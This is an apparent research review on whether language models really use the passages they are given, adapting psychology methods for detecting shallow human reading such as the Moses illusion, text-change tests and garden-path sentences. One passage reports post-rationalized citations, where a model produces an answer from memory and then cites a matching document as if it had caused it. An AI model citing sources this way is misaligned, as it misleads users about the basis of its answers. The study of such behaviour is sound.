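# Testing whether language models read the evidence they are given, with methods from research on human misreading

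## What it means to read evidence shallowly

People often read only as closely as the occasion requires, and they can miss a word that makes a sentence false or absurd. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists have measured lapses of this kind since 1981. People now give large language models contracts, medical notes and web pages and ask questions about the contents, and the psychologists' methods should help test how closely the models read. So far, researchers have given models some of the same isolated sentences, and have separately tested whether models stick to passages that a search system found. No published evaluation seems to apply these methods to models in full.

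When a model is given a passage and correctly answers a question about it, the answer does not show that the model used the passage. The model may have already known the answer or guessed it from the topic.

### Correct answers without reading

Much of the text that language models answer from reaches them through retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes the standard pipeline. An embedding model turns each document in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores these vectors in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the system finds the documents closest to it in meaning and adds their text to the language model's input, next to the question. The model then writes its answer.

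A model on its own gives the answer y to a question x with probability P(y | x), and with a retrieved document d the probability becomes P(y | x, d). The document may not make a difference. If training has already made the model nearly certain of y, the two probabilities are almost equal, and the answer looks the same with or without it. The same holds for text that a user pastes in. Both kinds of text are supplied evidence. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from training alone, which the literature calls parametric knowledge because it is held in the network's parameters.

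When a model's answer matches the correct one, the usual scoring cannot show whether the model extracted it from the text or recited it from memory. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) points this out and tests three Qwen2.5 models and GPT-4o-mini, all of them old by now, with and without a passage. It uses a lenient standard, counting a success whenever the model gives the words of the right answer an average probability above 5 percent. On questions from three standard collections, the models succeeded 52 to 62 percent of the time without a passage and 90 to 96 percent of the time with a passage that contained the answer. More than half of the successes with a passage may therefore not have depended on it.

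With newer models the overlap can be larger still. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 1,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam. It answered 91.2 percent correctly with no passage and about 96 percent with relevant passages. A model that ignored every passage would have scored only about five percentage points lower, which could easily go unnoticed. How much retrieval adds depends on the subject. In *RARE* (2026), it improved on stored knowledge alone by 7.12 percentage points on general Wikipedia questions and by 33.40 in the domain where it helped most. Questions about familiar encyclopaedic facts are therefore a poor test of reading, though many public question sets contain little else.

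A reader can also guess the right answer without having seen the passage before. Suppose a passage reports a trial of a new statin, and the question is which blood value the drug lowered. Anyone who knows what statins are for can answer "cholesterol" without looking at the results.

### Faithfulness and truth

Accuracy is also a misleading measure because the evidence itself can be wrong. Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the supplied evidence, whether or not that evidence is true. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) calls a model context-faithful if it answers only from the text in its prompt. In an example the paper repeats from earlier work, the passage names Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter and the model answers "Jack Dorsey". That answer is unfaithful, and would have been even while Dorsey held the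 job. Conversely, a model that copies an error from its passage "can be well grounded and still be wrong", in the words of Zhou and colleagues.

Close adherence to the evidence can lower a model's accuracy, so a test that scores only accuracy can favor a model that ignores its passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with the unaltered passages that a search had found. The model was instructed to answer only from the context, and it followed that instruction. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no passages, but "Not enough information" with passages from a search that hadn't found the answer. With three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

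Perez (2026) met the same problem with questions about city neighbourhoods in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*. Perez gave models a short brief of computed facts about a place, and observed that scoring answers against the real world cannot distinguish a model that uses the brief from one that ignores it and happens to be right.

Some researchers use "faithfulness" in a stronger sense. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that supports the answer. Both the answer and the citation are correct, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then looked for a matching document, which they call post-rationalization.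 In their experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalized.

The two senses are best kept separate. Faithfulness means that an answer agrees with the evidence, and use means that the answer causally depends on it. A reader can check faithfulness by comparing a single answer with the passage, but checking use requires comparing that answer with what the model would have answered if the passage had been different.

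### Good-enough processing in people

Psychologists encountered the same problem when testing human readers. *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities* (Swets, Desmet and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2001 experiment in which people read sentences such as *While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib*. They correctly answered that the baby played in the crib, but they were surprisingly inaccurate when asked whether Anna dressed the baby. The correct answer is no, because the grammar requires that Anna dressed herself. An experimenter who asked only about the crib would have concluded that they understood the sentence.

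Findings like this led Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, to dispute the assumption that people build complete and accurate representations of what they read or hear. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, argue that listeners build a representation suited to what they have to do next, which is usually to give a sensible reply. They seldom have to prove that they understood in detail. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviews the evidence, finds it mixed, and divides the theory into three claims.

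One form of shallow reading is leaving an ambiguity unresolved. In *The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated*, either woman may have done the scratching. Replacing "maid" with "son" makes the sentence clear, because "herself" can then only refer to the princess. People read the ambiguous version faster than the clear ones. According to the good-enough account, this is because they never decide who did the scratching and take away only that somebody did.

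Readers also rely on rules of thumb. In English, the first noun in a sentence usually names the one who acts, and dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs. When Ferreira played college students the sentence *The dog was bitten by the man* and asked who did the biting, a large proportion got it wrong. They had no trouble with *It was the man who bit the dog*, a rarer construction that puts the biter first. But the errors may arise in answering the question rather than in understanding the sentence. *Online representations of implausible non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough* (Cutter, Paterson and Filik, 2021) cites recent work that traces them to the demands of the task.

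The remaining claim is that people analyse a sentence deeply only when their task requires it. Swets and colleagues tested this on three groups of 48 students, using sentences like the one about the maid and the princess. After every such sentence, the first group answered a question about who scratched ("Did the maid scratch in public?") and the second answered a superficial one ("Was anyone humiliated?"). The third group got superficial questions only occasionally. Ambiguous sentences were read faster than unambiguous ones only when readers expected superficial questions. Readers who expected questions about the scratching slowed down over the words that settled who did it, and the advantage shrank.

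A rival explanation of the speed is that readers always pick an interpretation, and read ambiguous sentences faster only because no later word forces them to revise it. If so, the advantage should appear whatever questions readers expect, but here it depended on which questions they expected. Judging by how long they took to answer, even the readers who were asked about the scratching did not always settle on an interpretation.

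### A definition by behaviour

These errors resemble what a model does when it answers "Jack Dorsey" after being given a passage that names Musk. In both cases, an expectation about the world overrides what is written. But the explanation for the human errors does not carry over to models. Good-enough theories assume that people have limited time, attention and working memory, and save them where they can. Shallow reading in a person is incomplete analysis, and reading times or eye movements can give some independent evidence of it.

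Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network with no direct counterpart to skimming. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a representation of each one at every layer. Some recent designs limit which earlier tokens a given position can draw on, and models that write out their reasoning before answering can use more or less computation on a question. But the network still processes every word of the passage, so the claim that a model "did not read" a word in its input is literally false.

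A model reads evidence shallowly when a change in the evidence should change its answer but does not. More precisely, suppose passage E supports answer a to question q, and passage E′ differs from E in one detail and supports a different answer, a′. The model reads that detail shallowly if it gives the same answer to q with either passage. This definition applies to one detail and one question at a time, so a model can read the date in a contract shallowly and the names closely.

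Whether a model should follow a passage depends on its instructions. Zhou and colleagues report a case in which the small open model Llama-3-8B answered "Tomb Raider" both without a passage and with the original one. They then edited the passage so that it supported "Uncharted". When told to prefer its own knowledge where documents conflict with well-known facts, the model still answered "Tomb Raider". When given the same edited passage but told to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, it switched to "Uncharted". The first instruction allowed the model to disregard the passage, so its unchanged answer is not evidence of shallow reading. A fair test has to make clear that the answer should come from the passage.

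The case also shows that an unchanged answer reveals little about its cause. A model may represent the altered detail and then override it, or treat it as the writer's slip and correct it without saying so, as people sometimes do. Zhou and colleagues write that differences in output do not by themselves identify internal attention or the relative weight of memory and context. A behavioural definition leaves the mechanism open, which is an advantage as long as nobody takes the label as an explanation of the behaviour.

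### What a convincing test needs

A test of reading first needs evidence with a relevant detail that the tester can vary. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an invented organisation, the Aster Institute, which was founded in Northbridge in one version of a sentence and in Southbridge in the other. Everything else stays the same, so a model that uses the detail has to give a different answer for each version.

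Basmov and colleagues show the problem with testing a model on only one version of a text. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and supplied a sentence with the true answer, women's rights. Every model they tried scored at or near the maximum, but the scores were uninformative because the models could have answered from memory. When the sentences gave false answers instead, such as immigrants' rights, GPT-3.5 fell below 70 percent on a measure of overlap with the answer in the text, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. These models date from 2023, so only the contrast between the two conditions still matters.

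The failure rate on passages with altered facts shows whether a detail can change a model's answer when it contradicts the model's memory. It doesn't estimate how often the model errs in ordinary use, because, as the keynote overview *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) notes, such conflicts are rare in text that real search systems retrieve.

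The tester must also find out what the model already knows, usually with a closed-book baseline, which is the model's answer to the question with no evidence supplied. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the model to use only its own knowledge and to assume no external documents. Its analysis of how passages override memory covers only the questions that the model answered correctly under this prompt. The conditions with and without evidence never match perfectly, as *In RAG We Trust?* acknowledges, because an instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense without a context.

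Basmov and colleagues replaced Wollstonecraft with an invented subject, "the Zogloxians", so no model could have a stored answer, and a correct reply had to come from the sentence or a lucky guess. The models did almost perfectly. But shallow reading is most likely when a model can answer from memory, and invented subjects rule that out. Good results on fictional passages therefore show that a model can read a detail, but not that it will do so when the passage conflicts with a stored answer.

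Finally, the test needs intact passages as controls. A wrong answer to an edited passage means little if the model would have given it anyway, or if it cannot handle the unedited text either. In one part of their study, Zhou and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on both versions of each passage and analyzed the questions that each model had answered correctly from memory. The specific wrong answer that the edit supported made up at most 0.3 percent of replies with intact passages, and between 50 and 65 percent with edited ones, depending on the model and the instruction. Because the models almost never gave these answers with intact passages, we can conclude that the edits produced them.

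## How psychologists catch readers missing what a text says

Ordinary comprehension questions rarely expose careless readers, so psychologists write texts that close and careless readers should respond to differently. Many contain one wrong word that makes a sentence false or impossible. Others contain no mistake but describe an unlikely event or use grammar that misleads readers at first.

Much of the work comes from a few groups, notably Anthony Sanford's at the University of Glasgow. Bohan's thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2007), reviews the experiments up to that date and adds six more. Sanford supervised the thesis, so the review is an insider's account.

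### Distorted questions

Erickson and Mattson first reported the Moses illusion in 1981. They gave people general-knowledge questions and told them that some might be distorted and have no answer. In four of the questions, they replaced the correct term with a close substitute, a wrong word similar in meaning. Participants who noticed had to say so. Those who answered "two" to the question about Moses and the Ark had fallen for the illusion, provided they knew the story. The experimenters checked this later and, as Bohan explains, counted an error as missed only if the participant knew the correct term.

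*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that 52.3 percent of answers in this first study were illusory, or about two questions in four. Some questions misled participants much more often than others. The Moses question did so most often, with 81 percent of participants missing its error.

Readers who miss a wrong word seem to have read it. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud, so everyone who fell for the illusion had just said "Moses". Reading times also suggest that people read the word, because skipping it should have made them faster. In a 1990 experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people took longer to accept a distorted statement as true than to reject one as false. Reder and Kusbit found in 1991 that readers spent more time on a wrong word when they missed it than when they caught it.

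People might also notice the mistake and answer the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some participants to take every question literally and others to overlook small errors and answer the gist. If people normally notice the error and choose to ignore it, the literal task should be easier because it saves them a step. But the participants told to take questions literally were slower and made more mistakes.

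Speckmann and Unkelbach thought this argument relied too much on participants remembering and following their instructions. They gave 98 students in Germany 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always included "can't say" as an option. A participant who noticed the error could therefore report it without seeming uncooperative. The students still chose the illusory answer for 49 percent of the distorted questions. However, this experiment always listed the illusory answer first, as it did the correct answer to intact questions, so some students may just have learned to pick the top option. The next experiment compared the fixed order with a shuffled one.

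A test also needs intact questions, because some people are readier than others to report an error, and they will catch more distortions without reading any better. In the same data, the students chose "can't say" for an average of 7.88 of the 20 distorted questions, but also for 2.12 of the 20 intact ones, where that answer was wrong. Researchers separate sensitivity, which is how well a reader tells distorted questions from intact ones, from response bias, which is how ready the reader is to report an error, and a detection rate based on distorted questions alone mixes the two.

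The knowledge check matters just as much. When Speckmann and Unkelbach asked 120 other people from the same student population for the correct terms, only 69.7 percent of the answers were right. If the students in the experiment knew no more than that, ignorance could account for up to 30 of the 49 percentage points. That is an upper limit because people who don't know a fact will not always give the illusory answer. For their second experiment, the researchers tested the participants' own knowledge.

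Erickson and Mattson's second study turned the questions into statements, such as *Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark*, and asked participants whether each was true. Illusory answers fell to 26.5 percent. The rewording moved the critical name to the front, where it stands out more. Participants also no longer had to retrieve a number, and judging whether a sentence is true invites people to check all of it. The comparison can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the drop.

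The illusion also depends on the substitute. In a third study, Erickson and Mattson tried several names in the question about the Ark, and almost everyone noticed "Nixon". Names closer in meaning to Noah, such as Abraham, fooled more people. With these related names, about half of the answers were again illusory (48 percent according to Bohan, 52.3 percent according to Speckmann and Unkelbach).

Readers can also miss a wrong name that sounds like the right one. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people for the famous line that Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted such questions as valid, although they had not misperceived the name and knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. This Armstrong illusion was as common as the Moses illusion when the wrong names appeared in identical sentences, and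 a combination of the two was more common still. For example, one combined question asked about the 1868 impeachment of Andrew Johnson but named Lyndon Johnson, who shares his surname and also became president after an assassination. However, pairs of names that are alike only in sound are hard to find. Louis and Neil Armstrong were both famous Americans, and in a question about the moon landing the surname alone may be enough to satisfy a reader.

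These examples all test knowledge of particular people, but the procedure also works with the meanings of ordinary words. When Sanford and Bohan asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister, nearly 90 percent of people said yes, even though a man who has a widow is dead.

A drawback of distorted questions for studying how people use evidence is that participants have no passage to consult and answer from memory. "Two" is the right number whoever sailed the Ark, so they can reach it without using the name. The procedure shows whether people check a question's wording against what they know, but not how they would treat the same error in a document they had to rely on.

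### An impossible word in a passage

In 1993, Barton and Sanford tested people under conditions closer to ordinary reading. Their passage describes a tourist flight from Vienna to Barcelona that crashes on the border in the Pyrenees, scattering wreckage over France and Spain. The authorities are trying to decide where to bury the survivors, and the reader has to say where. The experimenters didn't warn participants that anything might be wrong. They counted the error, that survivors are alive, as detected if people mentioned it in their answer or said in an interview immediately afterwards that they had noticed it.

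Only 33 percent of readers noticed the error in a question about burying the survivors of a plane crash, who would still be alive. When the accident was a collision between bicycles, 80 percent noticed the error in the same question. Barton and Sanford explained the difference by how well a word fits the situation. They proposed that readers first check quickly whether a word belongs in the kind of event the text describes. "Survivors" fits a plane crash, so readers don't analyze it much further. The word is odd in a story about two cyclists, so readers stop to think about it.

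A stranger version of the passage supports this explanation. Barton and Sanford replaced "survivors" with "surviving dead", a phrase that contradicts itself and ought to be easier to spot. Detection fell from 66 to 23 percent. Readers seem not to have worked out the whole phrase because "dead" fits both a crash and a burial so well. Other researchers, including Hannon and Daneman, later replicated the findings.

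They also compared "survivors" with "injured", "wounded" and "maimed", and readers caught the error less often with those three words. Before drawing conclusions from this, they had asked people to define all four words. Only the definitions of "survivors" included being alive as part of the core meaning. For the other three, people took being alive for granted and left it out of their definitions. A reader who accepts that the authorities will bury the injured may have fully analysed the word and assumed that the injured had since died. Missing a supposed error is weaker evidence of shallow reading the more the error depends on an inference, such as that the injured are still alive.

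The survivors question has an advantage over the Moses question because it requires no special knowledge. Anyone who speaks English knows that survivors are alive, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why people miss the error. Participants also don't expect a mistake, so their performance should be closer to everyday reading than that of people looking for one.

But the procedure yields only one answer per reader, because the interview puts readers on the alert and they can't be tested again. Barton and Sanford used a single passage, and the share of readers who noticed "survivors" in the air crash was 66 percent in one experiment and 33 percent in another. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate. Some readers may also falsely claim to have noticed an error once the interview turns to it, though many of Barton and Sanford's participants were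 genuinely surprised.

### The text-change test

A reader can also miss something in a text that contains no error. In a text-change test, people read a short passage, then read it again after a brief delay, when one word may have changed, and report any difference. Sanford, Sturt and colleagues, in *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, adapted the test from vision experiments, in which people often fail to notice that part of a picture has changed between two views. The more thoroughly readers analysed a word, the more detail they should remember, and the smaller the change in meaning they should notice.

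Sturt and colleagues used the test in 2004 to examine focus, the part of a sentence that its grammar or context marks as important. One of their target sentences said that the man with the hat was arrested. Half the time, the sentence before it said that everybody was wondering which man had got into trouble, so the hat was important because it identified him. Otherwise, it said that people were wondering what was going on that night, and the hat was incidental. On the second reading, "hat" became either "cap", a close substitute, or "dog", a distant one.

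Readers noticed more changes when the word was in focus. They also noticed changes to a word with a distant meaning, such as "hat" to "dog", more often than changes to one with a close meaning, such as "hat" to "cap". Focus made more difference to close changes, so readers were especially likely to miss the change to "cap" when nothing drew attention to the hat. Sturt and colleagues concluded that people represent words at different levels of detail, which they called granularity. A reader with no interest in the man's appearance might remember only that he had something on his head, a description that fits a cap as well as a hat but doesn't fit a dog.

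This last result calls for caution, because if readers notice nearly all the distant changes anyway, focus has little room to improve their performance. It will then appear to help mainly with close changes, even if its real effect is the same for both. The result is more convincing because it appeared with two kinds of focus. In their other experiment, Sturt and colleagues shifted the focus through the grammar of the sentence itself, comparing *It was Jamie who really liked the cider* with *What Jamie really liked was the cider*. "Cider" then became "beer" or "drink". The experimenters classed "drink" as the distant change, but it doesn't contradict the original, because cider is a drink and the new sentence could still describe the same evening.

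Readers often miss changes that they have no reason to care about. Koh and colleagues wrote stories about two people at a restaurant and changed "they" to "he" or "she" on the second reading. Readers noticed 44 percent of these changes when the sentence was about something like enjoying the food, where it matters whether one person or both did it. They noticed 38.7 percent when it was about asking for a table, which one person does on behalf of both. The difference is small, but readers missed more than half of the changes in both cases.

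The test is flexible because it needs no false statements or prior knowledge, and an experimenter can change almost any word. But it also tests memory, so someone who fails to report a change may have analysed the word thoroughly and then forgotten it, or may remember it but fail to compare the two versions. Participants also know that a word may change, which could lead them to memorise the wording, as few people do when reading a newspaper. As with distorted questions, the experimenter needs trials with no change to measure how often people report a change that did not happen.

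### Who did what to whom

In the experiments described so far, participants missed individual words. Ferreira's 2003 study tested whether people understood how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Participants read or heard short sentences and named the person or animal that performed the action, or the one it was done to. In other trials they judged whether the event was plausible. Bohan reports that people made far more mistakes with passive sentences, such as "The dog was bitten by the man," than with active ones.

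Two rules of thumb could explain the errors. Readers may take the first noun to be the agent (the one who performs the action), or they may rely on what usually happens. The following four sentences show when each rule gives the right answer.

| Sentence | Actual biter | Treating the first noun as the agent | Relying on what usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | Dog | Right | Right |
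| The man bit the dog | Man | Right | Wrong |
| The man was bitten by the dog | Dog | Wrong | Right |
| The dog was bitten by the man | Man | Wrong | Wrong |

The implausible passive is the hardest because both rules lead readers to take the dog as the biter. An experimenter who used only that sentence could not tell which rule a reader had followed. Ferreira's participants coped well with the rarer *It was the man who bit the dog*, so neither expectations about dogs nor unfamiliar grammar can fully explain the difficulty, and the order of the nouns must matter too.

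Direct questions may influence the answer, so an alternative is to ask for a paraphrase. In 1974 Fillenbaum asked people to restate odd sentences such as *John got dressed and had a bath*, and their paraphrases consistently described something more normal. Wason and Reich did the same in 1979 with *No head injury is too trivial to be ignored*, which most people take as advice to treat every head injury seriously. It literally means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial, just as *No missile is too small to be banned* means that we should ban all missiles, however small.

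A paraphrase can reveal a misreading that the experimenter didn't think to ask about. But people may also correct a sentence on purpose when they paraphrase it, because they assume the writer made a mistake. Neither a paraphrase nor an answer to a question about who bit whom can show whether the reader misunderstood the sentence or understood it but didn't believe it.

### Misreadings that outlast the sentence

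Garden-path sentences lead nearly everyone to a wrong interpretation and then force them to revise it. The standard example is *The horse raced past the barn fell*, in which "raced" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "fell". The sentence is about a horse that somebody raced past the barn. Readers slow down or go back where their first interpretation fails, and psychologists long assumed that they then replace it with the right one.

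Christianson and colleagues tested that assumption in the 2001 experiment with Anna and the baby in the crib. Readers first assume that Anna is dressing the baby, then reach "played" and need a subject for it. Their correct answers about the crib show that they had revised their reading of the second half of the sentence. But their errors about whom Anna dressed suggest that they had made "the baby" the subject of "played" while still taking the baby to be the one Anna dressed.

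To interpret these answers, the experimenters needed a version of each sentence that does not mislead. Adding a comma after "dressed" produces one. Someone who reads the clear version might still assume that Anna dressed the baby, because babies need dressing. But that reason should apply equally to both versions, so it cannot explain why people gave the wrong answer more often after the misleading one.

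Critics have asked whether readers might just be making a reasonable guess. The sentence never says explicitly whom Anna dressed, so she could have dressed both herself and the baby. A Japanese experiment that Frances describes avoided this problem with sentences such as *The baby stared at the actress who spilled the champagne*. In Japanese, the words for spilling the champagne come before the word for the actress, so readers at first think the baby spilled it. The full sentence says outright that the actress did, but the early misreading persisted.

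A Czech experiment makes the usual interpretation less certain. Readers could at first take its sentences to mean that some boys had chased a dog and a cat, but the cat belonged to the next clause, where rodents were worrying it. As expected, the misleading sentences produced more wrong answers to questions about the first misreading, but they also produced more wrong answers about things that no reading of the sentence had suggested. The author concluded that garden-path sentences are simply hard, and that people make more errors of every kind after reading them. Frances suggests instead that people treat a difficult sentence as ambiguous and accept several interpretations, even ones the grammar rules out.

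To show that readers have kept a particular early interpretation of a sentence, an experimenter has to ask about errors that interpretation would not cause, as well as the misreading it would. Even then, readers answer after the sentence has ended, and researchers still dispute whether they make the mistake while reading or only when answering.

### Eye movements and brain potentials

All the evidence so far has come from what people say or which button they press, but a reader might register an error without becoming aware of it. Something like this happened in 1995, when Daneman and colleagues had people proofread a story. Errors that sounded like the right word, such as "hare" for "hair", disturbed readers' eye movements as much as other misspellings did, but the readers reported them much less often. In experiments with pictures, people who were not sure which of two objects had changed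 still guessed right more often than chance.

An eye tracker records how long the eyes rest on each word and when they return to an earlier one. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, used one while people read sentences such as one saying that Amanda was bouncing all over because she had taken too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers often failed to report that sedatives would not have this effect. According to Bohan, those who did report the problem showed no disturbance when they first reached the phrase, but they returned to it more often and looked at it for longer than at a normal phrase. Those who missed the problem read the phrase as they would have read a correct one.

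Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, also found that readers' eye movements were disrupted only when they reported the error. Across all the experiments in the thesis, however, Bohan found some hints that missed errors had affected eye movements too, but these were weak and need replication.

Undisturbed eye movements don't prove that a reader ignored a word. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* discusses texts that refer back to something by the wrong name. The time people spent on the name depended on how much it had in common with the right one, not on whether it was correct. A close substitute may therefore cause little delay even when the reader has partly processed its meaning.

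Electrodes on the scalp offer a more direct record by picking up small changes in voltage. Researchers average these over many words to isolate the brain's typical response to a particular kind of word. The most relevant response here is the N400, a negative shift that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *Time is of the Essence*, a review of this kind of research, recounts how Kutas and Hillyard discovered it by accident with sentences such as *I take my coffee with cream and dog*. Words that are hard to fit into their context produce a larger N400, so it seemed a natural way to test whether the brain registers an error that the reader misses.

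Bohan tested this on 27 people. Each item began with a sentence that set the scene, such as a pay dispute between lorry drivers and their employer. A second sentence then appeared one word at a time, every half second. In the correct version, the union rejected the final pay offer. In the other, the government rejected it, which makes no sense because the government was making the offer. Only that earlier word differed, so Bohan measured brain responses to the same word, "pay-offer", in both versions. Participants pressed a button marked "No Sense" as soon as they noticed an error, then explained what was wrong. For comparison, some items contained an obvious absurdity, such as washing the floor with a bucket of mud.

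Participants caught 98 percent of the obvious errors and 73 percent of the subtle ones. At electrodes along the middle of the head, the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds was 4.8 microvolts for correct words and 2.6 for obviously absurd ones, a clear N400. For subtle errors that people noticed, it was 4.9, about the same as for correct words. These errors instead produced a later, positive shift, with an average of 8.3 microvolts between 500 and 900 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for correct words. Other researchers have found a similar late response to role reversals, such as a cat that fled from the mice.

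At least in English, the N400 is a poor measure of whether someone has noticed this kind of error. People who spotted the government's mistaken role and explained it to the experimenter still showed no N400, so we can conclude little from its absence when people miss an error. The late response is more closely tied to noticing, but it may partly reflect the decision to press a button, which participants had to do straight away only when they found an error.

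When participants missed a subtle error, the voltage in the earlier period was 3.2 microvolts. This was lower than for correct words and resembled a small N400, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Bohan wanted about 40 readings per condition and had hoped that participants would miss half of the 90 errors. They missed only about 24 each, which made a small effect hard to confirm.

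Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, again found no N400 for the subtle errors and no evidence that readers had unconsciously detected the ones they missed. They drew a firmer conclusion, that readers who miss such an error don't use the relevant part of the word's meaning. Bohan co-wrote the paper and the design is very similar, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the thesis.

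The absence of the N400 depends on the language. Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing*, ran a spoken version of the experiment in German. Subtle errors that listeners noticed produced both an N400 and the late positive response. In two further experiments, one in German and one in English, the N400 again appeared only in German. Tune and colleagues suggest that speakers of the two languages differ in how much weight they give to the words themselves relative to their expectations. The original finding therefore applies to people reading or listening to English, not to hard-to-detect errors in general.

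The procedures therefore measure different things, and someone who does well on one of them may do badly on another.

| Procedure | What the reader does | Kind of miss it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted question | Answers a question or reports an error in it | Failing to check a word against a fact the reader knows |
| Impossible word in a passage | Answers a question about a story, without a warning | Accepting a word that suits the situation but makes the sentence absurd |
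| Text-change test | Compares a passage with an earlier version from memory | Retaining only the rough meaning of a word |
| Role reversal | Names who did what to whom, or paraphrases the sentence | Letting word order or expectation override the grammar |
| Garden-path sentence | Answers a question about the first, mistaken interpretation | Keeping an interpretation that the rest of the sentence rules out |
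| Eye movements and brain potentials | Reads while instruments record the response to each word | Passing over an error with no measurable reaction, as opposed to reacting without reporting it |

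## What makes people read more or less closely

Readers caught the error about burying survivors far more often after a bicycle accident than after a plane crash, although the question was the same. Psychologists have measured many other influences on how often people miss a detail, some in the text and others in the task or the reader. Several have been replicated across laboratories and languages, while others are supported by only one or two studies.

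### Fit between the wrong word and its context

The difference between the two accidents held across several wordings. According to a table of experiments in Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, Barton and Sanford varied whether the accident was mentioned early or late and whether the verbs were active or passive. In the four versions with a plane crash, 26 to 46 percent of readers noticed the error, compared with 73 to 93 percent in the four with a bicycle accident.

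Details that help readers answer a question can also make them less likely to notice an error in it. In another experiment, Barton and Sanford asked readers to suppose that an air crash had left many survivors, then asked where the survivors should be buried. About 76 percent of readers noticed the error. When the text also gave information relevant to choosing a burial place, only 49 percent did, perhaps because they could now start working out an answer.

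A wrong word can seem to fit because it resembles the right one or because the surrounding words belong to the same topic. Hannon and Daneman varied the two separately in 2001. When the wrong word closely resembled the right one, people responded correctly to 53 percent of questions with a strong context and 56 percent with a weak one. When the resemblance was weaker, they responded correctly to 64 and 68 percent. Resemblance therefore affected accuracy about three times as much as context did in these questions.

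Two Dutch studies found that people miss a substituted word more often when it closely resembles the correct one. In van Oostendorp and de Mul's study, people missed 29 percent of close substitutes and 16 percent of more distant ones. In an experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, the figures for statements were about 25 and 10 percent. Resemblance is therefore among the best-established factors.

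Grammatical errors can also be harder to notice when the words in a sentence are related in meaning. Newman and colleagues gave people sentences such as *The bellman serve the traveler* and *The boy find the mayor*, where the verbs should be "serves" and "finds". Frances reports that people made more mistakes judging the faulty sentences when the noun and verb were related in meaning, as "bellman" and "serve" are.

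### Emphasis

In 1988, Brédart and Modolo ran the classic test of focus, the part of a sentence that the grammar emphasises. They gave people statements in French, warned them that some might contain errors, and asked whether each was true. One version put the wrong name in focus, as in *It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark*, and the other put something else in focus, as in *It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark*. Participants caught 90.8 percent of the errors when the name was in focus and 65.9 percent when it was not.

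The emphasised name also came earlier in the sentence, so its position could have helped. An experiment in English by Baker and Wagner makes that less likely. They hid false information in paragraphs and asked people to underline it. Readers found 80 percent of the errors in main clauses and 69 percent of those in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined two clauses of equal rank, they found 78 percent in one position and 79 percent in the other. Detection depended on whether the grammar presented the information as the main point or as an aside.

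Print can have a similar effect. When Brédart and Docquier put the wrong name in underlined capitals, people caught 86.5 percent of the errors, compared with 68.3 percent when another word was in capitals. But people may simply take the capitals as a hint about where to object. Kamas, Reder and Ayers tested this in 1996 by separating people's sensitivity to errors from their readiness to report them, or response bias. When they told people that the capitals might help, misses fell from 36 to 23 percent, at least partly because people were readier to report errors. Without that hint, misses fell only from 32 to 27 percent. This time sensitivity did improve, but response bias also shifted.

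Bohan describes an experiment in which bold type helped readers notice contradictions only when it fell on one of the conflicting words. One passage said that armed police had ransacked a bank. While answering questions about such passages, readers noticed 36 percent of the errors whichever of the two conflicting words was in bold (here, "police" or "ransacked"). They noticed 27 percent when an irrelevant word or nothing was in bold.

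Text-change tests show the same benefit from grammatical focus (as in the experiments by Sturt and colleagues), italics and vocal stress. But the benefit may not last. In *Hungarian Structural Focus*, Káldi, Szöllösi and Babarczy (2021) tested memory for short stories in Hungarian, which marks focus by placing a word directly before the verb. People remembered the focused words better when tested immediately after a story, but not when tested two minutes after a block of six stories. A delayed test could therefore miss a real effect of emphasis.

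### Difficult sentences

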